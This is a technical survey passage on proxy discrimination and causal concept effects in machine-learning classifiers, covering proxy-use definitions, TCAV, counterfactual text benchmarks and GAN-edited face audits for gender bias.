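Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove a related result for a simpler test, under which a decision is biased if changing only the protected attribute would change it. If another variable is a proxy for the attribute, two decision rules can agree on every real person even though only one of them is biased by this test. In the German credit data they use, all the single applicants who want a loan for a car are men. The rules "approve single applicants who want a car" and "approve single men who want a car" therefore approve the same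 people. Only the second is biased, because it would reject a single woman who wants a car, and the data contain no such applicant.

### From program text to hidden units

Datta and colleagues search for proxy use by measuring the association and influence of every sub-expression in a program. They did this for decision trees, and their software also handles random forests, linear models and rule lists. A deep network can be written in the same small programming language, but the program would be impractically large.

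Another obstacle besides size is that the most obvious intermediate computations in a network's program are its individual hidden units, while gender is encoded in a combination of many. In the face embedding that Parde and colleagues studied, gender accounted for at most 4.1% of any unit's variance. A search through single units would find no proxy use unless $\varepsilon$ were tiny, even if the units together passed gender directly to the output. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong influence.

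The verdict can also depend on which units the network has. In the rewritten version of the toy network, with $u_1 = s + l$ and $u_2 = s - l$, only $u_1$ influences the output, and its association with gender is 0.46. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, an auditor who checks the units in this layer will find proxy use in the original network and none in the rewritten one, although the two networks give the same output for every photograph.

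The obvious remedy is to consider combinations. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, did so for models of the form $\hat Y = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$. They count as an intermediate computation any sum

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1,$$

that is, any sum of fractions of the terms the model adds up. Association is the squared correlation between $P$ and $Z$, and influence is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of $\hat Y$.

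They tested this on a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measures race. The strongest association between any single input and racial composition was 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another combination had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output. This is possible because other terms cancel most of its variation.

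The limits on $\alpha$ matter because without them, gender could seem to influence a network that ignores it. If we allowed any combination of hidden units, we could write the output of the network $y = l$, which ignores $s$, as $(l - s) + s$. Holding $l - s$ fixed and changing $s$ would then change the output. The impossibility proof uses the same cancellation. Yeom and colleagues' rule excludes it because $s$ has weight zero in $y = l$, and any fraction of zero is still zero. But the rule starts from a given list of terms, and rewriting the layer in other units changes the list, so someone has to decide which internal variables count before the definition gives an answer.

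Once that decision is made, the definition is useful for a face embedding, with the gender direction as $U$. The influence of $U$ is the share of match decisions that flip when we replace one photograph's position along that direction with another person's. In the earlier example, the association is nearly perfect, but women and men are only 0.02 apart along the direction, so the swap flips hardly any decisions and the influence is close to zero.

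### Which uses are acceptable

Datta and colleagues say that a program discriminates by proxy only if a "normative judgment oracle" rejects at least one of its proxy uses. The oracle stands for a person or institution that examines the intermediate computation and decides whether its use is appropriate. They note that US courts don't treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when these attributes correlate strongly with race. An oracle that followed this practice for gender might accept the toy network $y = l$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

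A proxy's association with an attribute and its influence on a model's decisions can't settle whether using it is acceptable. Datta and colleagues found that a model predicting school grades used short study time, which was a proxy for alcohol use. They consider this acceptable because study time obviously bears on grades. They also trained two models for targeting credit card advertisements and looked for proxies for health. They accept a proxy based on income in the model that identified people who already had credit cards, but have doubts about one based on the number of children in the model that identified people with student loans. Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), point out that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies, and that withholding them makes decisions less accurate.

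Yeom and colleagues build part of this judgment into their search by letting the user exempt one input. They imitated a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting and exempted gang membership. After that, every remaining proxy's association with race was below 0.033. In the crime-rate model, exempting any one input made little difference because other inputs could take its place.

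The oracle judges only the proxy uses that the search finds. If gender is spread across hidden units and the search checks them one at a time, it may find no proxy use for the oracle to judge.

### Other definitions of proxy discrimination

The simplest notion is correlation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes, whatever the model does with them. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph instead. For them a proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that we choose to label as a proxy. A predictor $R$ shows no discrimination based on a proxy $P$ if

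$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'.$$

Tschantz also discusses the policy of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which brings cases only if the overall outcome differs between groups as well. Applied to the loan rules, these notions give every possible pair of verdicts:

| Definition | Does the no-use rule count? | Does the masked rule count? |
|---|---|---|
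| Correlated input | Yes | Yes |
| Datta and colleagues, perfect proxies | No | Yes |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, with zip code as the proxy | Yes | No |
| Commission's policy | No | No |

Kilbertus and colleagues' definition reverses the verdicts of Datta and colleagues'. Under the no-use rule, moving everyone from w1 to w2 changes their chance of an offer from 100% to 0%. Under the masked rule, the chance is 50% whether everyone lives in w1 or w2. Tschantz notes that Kilbertus and colleagues treat such cancelling as a reason to absolve a model. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that their approach also needs a correct causal graph, whereas Datta and colleagues' approach needs only the program and data on the population.

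Some definitions of proxy discrimination also depend on why a feature is useful. Weerts and colleagues give examples for a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. An insurer commits proxy discrimination if it uses membership of a patient support group to predict health costs, and the prediction works because members carry the gene for Huntington's disease. It isn't proxy discrimination if an employer judges applicants by their vocabulary, which reflects education, and education happens to correlate with religion.

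For British courts to find that a criterion directly discriminates, everyone it disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has that characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool admitted people free from the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, and it didn't matter that it affected only those aged 60 to 64.

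Lenders often screen inputs before any model uses them. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, written at the lender Upstart, proposes flagging an input if members of a protected group make up at least a share $T$ of the people in some range of its values:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of the population and $B$ is the strength of evidence the lender chooses to require. With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. This too is a one-way test, and the lender still needs to make exceptions. Sharma notes that credit scores differ between groups but that lenders have agreed to accept them.

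Tschantz concludes that no single definition is clearly right and that "proxy discrimination" covers several related concerns. He doubts that the term can separate permitted models from forbidden ones, because a narrow definition would leave out much of what worries people and a broad one would forbid almost all classification. His doubts apply less to the more specific question of whether a model uses an attribute, where each definition at least makes clear what it measures.

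Even that question is hard to test for photographs. Weerts and colleagues explain that an auditor has to change the proxy and run the model again, which is easy if the proxy is a column such as relationship status. Skin colour in a photograph is a pattern across many pixels, so the auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that affect the output most, cannot replace this test because those pixels may matter for reasons unrelated to skin colour.

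## Defining the effect of a concept by changing the input

An auditor who had pairs of photographs that differed in only one property could run the network on both pictures in each pair and average the differences in output. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept as this average and call it the causal concept effect.

### The definition

Besides the equation for the image, their structural causal model has one that produces all the concepts together from noise:

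$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(e_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, e_I)$$

The network then computes its output $f(I)$. To intervene on $C_0$, let $h$ produce all the concepts as usual, then overwrite $C_0$ with a chosen value before $g$ makes the image. The causal concept effect is the difference this makes to the average output:

$$E[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - E[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

Overwriting $C_0$ doesn't touch the other concepts or the noise, so this is the same as an average over matched pairs of images:

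$$E\big[f(g(1, C_1, \dots, C_k, e_I)) - f(g(0, C_1, \dots, C_k, e_I))\big]$$

A simpler calculation compares the images that happen to have the concept with those that don't:

$$E[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1] - E[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0]$$

This is the observed difference, which includes any confounding.

The causal concept effect depends on both the network and $g$. If $g$ is the process that produces photographs of real streets, adding a car may also add a shadow and hide a bicycle. If $g$ pastes the same cut-out of a car onto existing pictures, adding a car changes much less. Two different values for the effect of "car" on the same classifier can therefore both be correct.

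The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, a person's hair can't become blond and stay black. People disagree about whether the assumption makes sense for gender.

### The toy network

In the toy network, $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$, where $s$ is female-typical face shape and $l$ is long hair. Because 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair, the average output is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ for women and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for men, an observed difference of 0.8. How much of this difference is the effect of gender depends on why long hair is more common among the women.

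Suppose gender influences how people wear their hair. Setting everyone's gender to female then gives everyone a female-typical face shape and raises the share with long hair to 80%, while setting it to male does the reverse. The total effect is 0.8, the entire observed difference. If we hold hair fixed and change only face shape, the direct effect is 0.5. The other 0.3 comes from the change in hair.

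Now suppose that hair length is unrelated to gender in the wider population, but whoever collected the photographs mostly picked long-haired women and short-haired men. Changing someone's gender would not change their hair length, so the effect is 0.5 even though the observed difference is still 0.8.

Both stories produce the same photographs, labels and outputs, so we can't find out which is true by collecting more photographs in the same way. We would have to know something about hairstyles or about how the collector chose the pictures.

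The effect of hair length is easier to pin down. Changing $l$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5 in both stories, because neither face shape nor gender depends on hair. (The observed difference between long-haired and short-haired people is again 0.8, if there are equally many men and women.)

In Goyal and colleagues' equations, intervening on one listed concept doesn't change the others, so choosing the list is part of defining the effect. If hair length is on the list, the effect of gender is 0.5 in both stories. If it isn't, $g$ has to produce the hair, and the effect in the first story becomes 0.8. If hair length and face shape are both on the list alongside gender, the effect is zero because everything the network responds to stays fixed.

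### Coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues tested their definition on pictures that they could alter exactly. Each picture contains one bar, and a small classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept is the bar's colour, red or green. To find the true effect, they recoloured the bar in every test picture without changing its position or width, then averaged the change in the classifier's output. They trained a separate classifier for each degree of correlation between colour and orientation.

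| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In the first row, recolouring the bars changes nothing, but the observed difference is 0.21. This difference comes from a larger share of the red bars being horizontal. If half of all the bars are horizontal and the classifier is always right, it labels 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars as horizontal, a difference of 0.20.

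The same calculation for the second row gives 0.98, which is the observed difference an accurate classifier would have if it ignored colour completely. This classifier's output shifts by 0.58 when the bar changes colour, yet its observed difference is only slightly higher, at 1.00. When the correlation is this strong, the observed difference is nearly useless for finding out whether a classifier relies on colour.

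A strong correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee a large effect either. In another test, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Given enough training pictures, the classifier learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero.

### What TCAV measures

The last column of the table comes from TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", a widely used method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works as follows:

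1. Collect example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart in one layer, which gives a direction $v$ for the concept.
3. For each picture of a class, such as zebras, calculate how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along $v$. This is the gradient of the score multiplied by $v$.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the result is positive.

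Kim and colleagues repeat this with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

A TCAV score isn't on the same scale as a causal effect. It uses only the sign of each result, so a direction that raises the class score by a tiny amount for every picture gets the maximum score of 1. The 0.76 in the first row of the table therefore can't be compared directly with the true effect of 0.00. But it should still worry users of TCAV, because it is well above 0.5 for a classifier that ignores colour. In the 90/10 test, where the true effect was also zero, the TCAV score was 1.0.

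The toy network shows how this can happen. A simple choice of direction is the average activations of women minus those of men. For the units $s$ and $l$ this is $(1, 0.6)$. The gradient of $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and multiplying the two gives

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8,$$

which is exactly the observed difference. The two always agree when the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the network computes $y = l$ and ignores face shape, the result is 0.6, which again equals the observed difference, and the TCAV score for gender is 1. Kim and colleagues train a probe instead of subtracting averages, so their numbers would differ, but their direction also includes hair length if the probe gives it any weight.

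TCAV did better in Kim and colleagues' own test. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the captions were correct. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. But in their examples of the caption concept, they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the examples of the word "cab" contained no cabs. It is harder to remove hair length from a portrait while keeping gender. Kim and colleagues also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in widely used image classifiers. That could partly be due to other things the example pictures of women had in common.

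### Estimating the effect with generated images

When researchers can't edit a picture exactly, they need a model of how pictures arise. Goyal and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. In their version, both networks also receive the concept and the class label, so that $z$ can be left to describe everything else. They estimate the effect in two ways:

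- **Decoder only.** Draw a random $z$ and decode it twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent, keeping $z$ and the class label the same. Run the classifier on both images, and average the difference over many draws.
- **Encoder and decoder.** Encode a real image, flip the concept and decode the result. Compare the classifier's output for the real image with its output for the generated one.

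The second method has the advantage that it can be used to study particular images, such as the ones that the classifier gets wrong, but it was much less accurate on the coloured bars. Where the true effects were 0.58 and 0.39, the decoder alone gave 0.59 and 0.44, while the encoder and decoder gave 0.30 and 0.04. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. At the strongest correlation, the true effect was 0.694, and the two methods gave 0.651 and 0.345 respectively. On coloured digits, however, both came within 0.005 of the true effect. The second method may be less accurate because it compares a real image with a generated one, so any flaws that the decoder introduces affect only one side of the comparison.

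The next experiment used faces from CelebA. The classifier labelled each face as male or female, and the concept was blonde hair. Because gender was the output, the experiment measures how much hair colour affects predicted gender, not the effect of gender on anything.

Goyal and colleagues selected the training photographs to create different correlations between gender and hair colour. They had no true effect to compare with, so they used StarGAN, a separate network that edits photographs, to produce a substitute.

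| Blonde women | Blonde men | StarGAN | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |

All three estimates are well below the observed difference, so much of that difference is probably due to confounding. The close match between StarGAN and the encoder-and-decoder method is weaker evidence than it looks, because both compare a real photograph with an edited one. On the bars and the bathrooms, this kind of comparison often gave estimates that were far too low. If it does the same here, both columns could be too low.

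Goyal and colleagues also propose two checks for cases where nobody knows the true effect. The first uses the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. On the coloured digits, the estimate was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The maximum is 0.2 because they average over ten classes, and moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. The second check adds a dummy concept at random to half the images, which should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003.

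They stress that passing a check doesn't prove the estimate right, though failing one is a bad sign. The dummy concept is also an easy case, since it is unrelated to everything else in the image. A generator that always lengthened the hair when it made a face more feminine could pass both checks. They report these results only for the digits, so the checks don't add to our confidence in the face estimates.

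### When one concept changes another

Goyal and colleagues' definition holds the other listed concepts fixed, but some concepts influence others. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) therefore use a structural causal model of the concepts in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. They encode a photograph, change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and decode the result. If the causal model contains an arrow from age to grey hair, making someone older may also turn their hair grey. They compare the new image with a reconstruction of the original from the same $z$, so the decoder's flaws affect both images.

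Dash and colleagues used this method to audit a classifier that labels CelebA faces as attractive or not. Their measure of bias is the share of faces that switch to "attractive" minus the share that switch away from it. Giving faces brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6% of the labels, and 94.2% of those changes were towards "attractive", so the bias was 0.164. With brown hair alone, the bias was 0.041. They did not change the attribute "male", because they thought that social perceptions of gender were too inconsistent to give a clear causal graph.

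Bjøru and colleagues published a framework with a similar design in December 2025. It combines the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a generator, again StarGAN, that turns concepts into images. They calculate a probability of sufficiency instead of an average difference. For makeup and attractiveness, this is the probability that a face without makeup, which the classifier labelled "not attractive", would be labelled "attractive" if it had makeup. This probability counts label changes in only one direction, whereas opposite changes cancel in an average difference, so the two measures aren't comparable.

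In the causal model, makeup can change whether a face counts as having a pointy nose or arched eyebrows. Among young women, the probability that makeup would be sufficient was 0.410 when these features could change with it and 0.353 when they were held fixed. Most of the increase probably comes from the nose, since the probability of being sufficient alone was 0.350 for a pointy nose and 0.034 for arched eyebrows.

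The 0.410 depends on the exact equations in the causal model. Bjøru and colleagues calculate that any set of equations that fits the data and the causal graph would give between 0.401 and 0.442. The toy network shows why there is a range at all. Suppose that gender influences hair and that the network accepts a face only if $y = 1$. A short-haired man has $y = 0$. If he were a woman, he would be accepted if he also had long hair. We know that 80% of women have long hair, but not which of the men would have it if they were women:

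- If all the long-haired men would still have long hair, 60% of all men would gain it. They are three quarters of the short-haired men, so the probability is 75%.
- If none of the long-haired men would keep it, every short-haired man would have to gain it, and the probability is 100%.

The data are consistent with any value in between. If we hold hair fixed instead, a short-haired man reaches only $y = 0.5$, so the probability is zero.

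Similarly, the age classifier labelled the woman in one photograph as young, and still did so after StarGAN aged her face, unless StarGAN also gave her grey hair or glasses. The probability that being old would change her label was 0.121 if hair and glasses could change with her age, and zero if they couldn't. Across all the faces labelled young, allowing those changes made little difference (0.972 and 0.966).

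Someone also has to decide which correlations are causal. Bjøru and colleagues let a large language model choose the directions of the arrows in the graph, and added some constraints of their own. One arrow runs from gender to smiling. They kept it after discussing whether society's expectations affect how much men and women smile or whether the correlation comes from how the photographs were selected. They treated the correlation between age and gender in CelebA as an artefact and removed it. In the toy network, the same choice determines whether the effect of gender is 0.8 or 0.5.

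They argue that the total effect is more reliable than the direct effect because only the direct effect depends on how detailed the list of concepts is. For example, if age is the only concept listed, its whole effect on the classifier is direct, but if the list also includes every visible sign of age, none of its effect is direct.

This is a good argument for preferring total effects if the causal model is right. Leaving a concept off the list can still cause problems in practice, as they acknowledge, because the generator may learn to change it anyway. In the toy network's second story, a generator trained only on gender labels would probably lengthen the hair whenever it made a face female, giving an estimate of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5.

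Some of their results suggest that StarGAN changed more than it was supposed to. Giving young women a "5 o'clock shadow" (stubble) was sufficient, with probability 0.139, to make the classifier label them attractive. The stubble itself seems unlikely to be the cause. Bjøru and colleagues point out that StarGAN represents age only as young or old, so it can make a nearly old face look younger even when age is supposed to stay the same. This could explain some of the switches to "attractive".

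Bjøru and colleagues also compared their results with TCAV. For women labelled "not attractive", arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. Yet among the young women with that label, adding arched eyebrows was rarely sufficient to change it (0.034), and removing them from those who had them was sufficient more often (0.085). The results differ partly because TCAV fully counts even a small push in the right direction, which may not be enough to change a label. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated features also inflate the TCAV score.

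### Restaurant reviews and CVs

With text, researchers can avoid image generators by asking people to write the alternative version. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *CEBaB*, a set of restaurant reviews for testing methods that explain language models. They started with 2,299 real reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed: the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, if a review praised the lobster and complained about the waiter, an editor might make the lobster terrible and leave the complaint about the waiter unchanged. This gave 15,089 texts in total. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars.

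The edited pairs show how an aspect affects human ratings and the output of any model that predicts those ratings. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
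| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. Both sets rank in the same order, but the effect of service is about 45% larger for BERT than for people.

They then tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without access to the edited reviews. The methods included TCAV and several others that use the model's hidden layers. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds another real review that has the desired aspects, according to a classifier, and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two other methods matched it on any measure.

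CEBaB's editors held everything else constant, so the benchmark can't test what happens when one concept changes another. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERTy* to test this. It contains three sets of synthetic texts: interviews with nurses about their work, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. For each set, they wrote a full structural causal model. They used its equations to generate values for the concepts, and the language model GPT-4o turned these into a text of 300 to 350 words, guided by a template and some invented personal details. To change a concept, they kept all the noise values, the template and the personal details, recalculated the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again.

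In one example they change a nurse from male to female, and the nurse's department changes from psychiatry to intensive care. The equation for the department is

$$D = \text{round}(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + e),$$

where $G$ is 1 for men, $R$ is a code for race (0 for this nurse), and the departments are numbered from 0 to 3. If the noise $e$ is 0.8, a man gets $1.7$, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry), and a woman gets $1.2$, which rounds to 1 (intensive care).

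The rewritten interview also contains a change that does not follow from any equation. The male nurse first trained as a registered nurse, while the female nurse trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. The measured effect includes any influence of such details. This is consistent with the definition, since GPT-4o is part of the generating process here.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. Matching did best again, this time using a language model trained on the same task to find similar texts. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ranked the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the alternative version gave an error of 0.55 and ranked the effects correctly 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. In earlier work on CEBaB, that method had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues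 think it did well there because language models and human editors make the same kind of minimal edit.

They also tried telling the language model which concepts should stay fixed and which could change. They write that this worked best, but in their results, telling the model to keep all the other concepts fixed gave a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57).

The job applications show how much the choice of intervention matters for gender. In that causal model, gender affects the applicant's quality only through education, which affects quality both directly and through work experience, certificates and volunteering. If a model judged quality perfectly, editing only the words that reveal gender, as CEBaB's editors would, wouldn't change its judgement. If education and everything it affects also changed as a result, the model's judgement would change by 0.369, measured by adding up the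 absolute changes in the probabilities of the three possible ratings.

The three models that Toker and colleagues trained on these data came fairly close to that figure, with 0.361, 0.398 and 0.432. GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained on the task, had 0.208. Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers deliberately made it less sensitive to demographic attributes. But in these applications a model can respond to the change in gender by responding to education, so GPT-4o's low figure could also mean that it gives education less weight than the equations do.

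## Measuring the effect of gender with edited faces

Researchers usually generate matched portraits because they can't photograph the same person as both a man and a woman. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* to find out why gender classifiers make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others.

The edited faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into pictures, and a second network learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Training continues until the generator produces convincing portraits of people who don't exist. The list of numbers that produces a portrait is called its latent vector. Small changes to this vector make small changes to the face, and many attributes each vary mainly along a single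 direction.

### From random numbers to matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 5,000 latent vectors at random and generate a face from each.
2. Have people rate each face for perceived gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, makeup and smiling, and for how fake it looks.
3. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent vector. This gives a direction $n$ along which the predicted rating rises fastest.
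4. Adjust the directions so that moving along one of them leaves the predictions for the other attributes unchanged.
5. Pick a random starting point, shift it until the predictions for the attributes of interest are all neutral, and generate faces at set distances on either side.

They preferred human ratings to an existing classifier's labels because a classifier that associates long hair with women would pass that association on to the directions.

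For the fourth step, suppose that latent vectors had only two numbers, that the direction for gender were $n_g = (1, 0)$, and that the direction for hair length were $n_h = (0.6, 0.8)$. Moving one unit along $n_h$ would then change the predicted gender by 0.6. Subtracting the part of $n_h$ that lies along $n_g$ gives

$$v_h = n_h - (n_h \cdot n_g)\,n_g = (0, 0.8),$$

and moving along $v_h$ changes the hair without changing the predicted gender. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' examples, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine before this adjustment but not after it. The adjustment made little difference to skin colour, whose direction was already nearly at right angles to the others.

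This protects only the attributes that people rated, and only to the extent that a linear model can predict them.

### Parliament photographs and edited faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 grids of eight faces, one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every attribute of every face, and the study used these ratings as ground truth instead of the intended values. A gender classifier's prediction therefore counted as an error when it differed from the gender that raters perceived.

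They discarded faces that looked fake, along with faces that the raters placed near the middle of the scale for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed children and teenagers, leaving 5,335 faces, because they wanted to compare the results with photographs of members of parliament, who are all adults.

The parliament photographs come from the websites of six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used such photographs to test commercial gender classifiers, which made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers with the same architecture, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced collection. Both classifiers also did much worse on dark-skinned women when tested on the team's copy of the parliament photographs.

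On the edited faces, the classifiers again made more errors on women than on men, but skin tone had no consistent effect. Women with short hair were harder to classify than women with longer hair. Age, makeup and facial hair also affected the error rate.

The likely explanation is that hair length and skin colour are correlated in the parliament photographs, where almost no light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that relies on hair length will then make more mistakes on dark-skinned women, even if it ignores skin colour. The parliament photographs suggest reducing these errors by adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the edited faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

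The result for skin tone is less certain than the result for hair. When the generator changed a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, and nobody had rated the faces for earrings. Earrings could make dark-skinned women easier to classify and so hide a real effect of skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues also didn't test the commercial systems on the edited faces, so hair length may not explain those systems' errors.

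### Adjusting for what the edits changed

Because edits often change more than they should, Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the ratings in a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong, and $x_1, \dots, x_{17}$ are yes-or-no variables such as "long hair" and "beard", the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_{17}x_{17}.$$

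The coefficient $\beta_j$ is meant to capture the effect of changing $x_j$ while everything else stays the same. They list three conditions for reading it that way:

- **The model fits.** The effects of different attributes have to add up on this scale. They don't quite, since hair length mattered for women and hardly at all for men.
- **Nothing relevant is missing.** Any other attribute that affects errors and is correlated with $x_j$ has to be in the model. The earrings violate this condition.
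- **Nothing in the model is a result of $x_j$.** Otherwise, that variable absorbs part of the effect.

The third condition is awkward for gender because beards and makeup remained strongly correlated with gender in the edited faces, and the regression includes both. If changing them is part of how the edit makes a face male or female, the coefficient for gender leaves out the effect that gender has through them, so it is closer to a direct effect than to a total effect.

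Balakrishnan and colleagues say that their measurements are valid across populations because the measurements describe the algorithm, not the people in the test set. This claim is too strong. If hair length affects errors only for women, its average effect depends on how many of the faces are female. The effect also depends on what the generator does when it lengthens someone's hair.

### Effects on output and effects on error

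A gender classifier is supposed to respond to gender, so a large effect of gender on its output is not a fault. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore measured errors. An attribute's effect on the output can be quite different from its effect on the error rate.

Suppose the toy network $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$ is a gender classifier that labels a face female if $y$ is above a threshold. Long hair raises $y$ by 0.5 for everyone. With a threshold of 0.6, the network misclassifies only the 20% of women who have short hair. With a threshold of 0.4, it misclassifies only the 20% of men who have long hair. The effect of hair on $y$ is the same in both cases, but the gender gap in errors is reversed.

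The threshold may matter for the edited faces too. Long hair didn't cause more errors on men, and Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is because the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. But a threshold that favours "male" could produce the same pattern. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their classifiers made most of their errors on female faces, and they found that 0.8 gave fewer errors overall.

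Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, provide an example from real photographs. Their classifier detects smiles in CelebA, and its overall accuracy is similar for the two labelled genders:

| | Labelled female | Labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | 16.5% | 11.9% |
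| Smiling faces classified as unsmiling | 5.0% | 11.2% |

The classifier is more likely to detect a smile on a woman than on a man, so it mistakenly detects more smiles on women and misses fewer real ones. These figures are observational, so they don't show whether gender, makeup or something else causes the difference.

### Editing faces without editing gender

To test individual attributes, Denton and colleagues edited faces with a GAN trained on CelebA. For each attribute, they collected 800 latent vectors for photographs with the attribute and 800 for photographs without it, then used most of them to fit a direction. They balanced smiling and labelled gender across the two groups so that the direction for makeup, for example, wouldn't also add a smile.

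Their main measure is the change in the smile score when they add an attribute's direction to a generated face's latent vector, again averaged over matched pairs.

They also counted how often the classification flipped from "smiling" to "not smiling" and the reverse. Several edits that should have been irrelevant, including those to age, makeup and facial hair, changed the output even though the mouth looked the same. The scores changed most for faces that were already near the decision threshold.

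They chose not to edit the attribute "Male". CelebA treats gender as binary and obvious from a photograph, and its celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. They argued that such an edit would only change a set of correlated features, and that publishing the results could reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way.

Denton and colleagues checked the edits by eye and left a study with independent raters for later. They noticed that changing makeup sometimes also changed hair length or added or removed a beard. The measured effect of makeup could therefore include effects of hair and beards, despite the balancing.

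### Changing only the face

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited the gender of faces in photographs to test whether commercial image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai respond to it when they attach labels such as "nurse" or "scientist". Whether someone is a nurse doesn't depend on how feminine their face looks, so the researchers could measure changes in output without knowing which labels were correct.

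Their editor has an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder also receives a separate number for gender. They trained a third network to predict gender from the encoder's output, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. The decoder then has to take gender from the separate number, which the researchers can set. They also gave the decoder numbers for attributes such as smiling and age, and kept these fixed. They pasted only the edited facial skin back into the photograph, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same.

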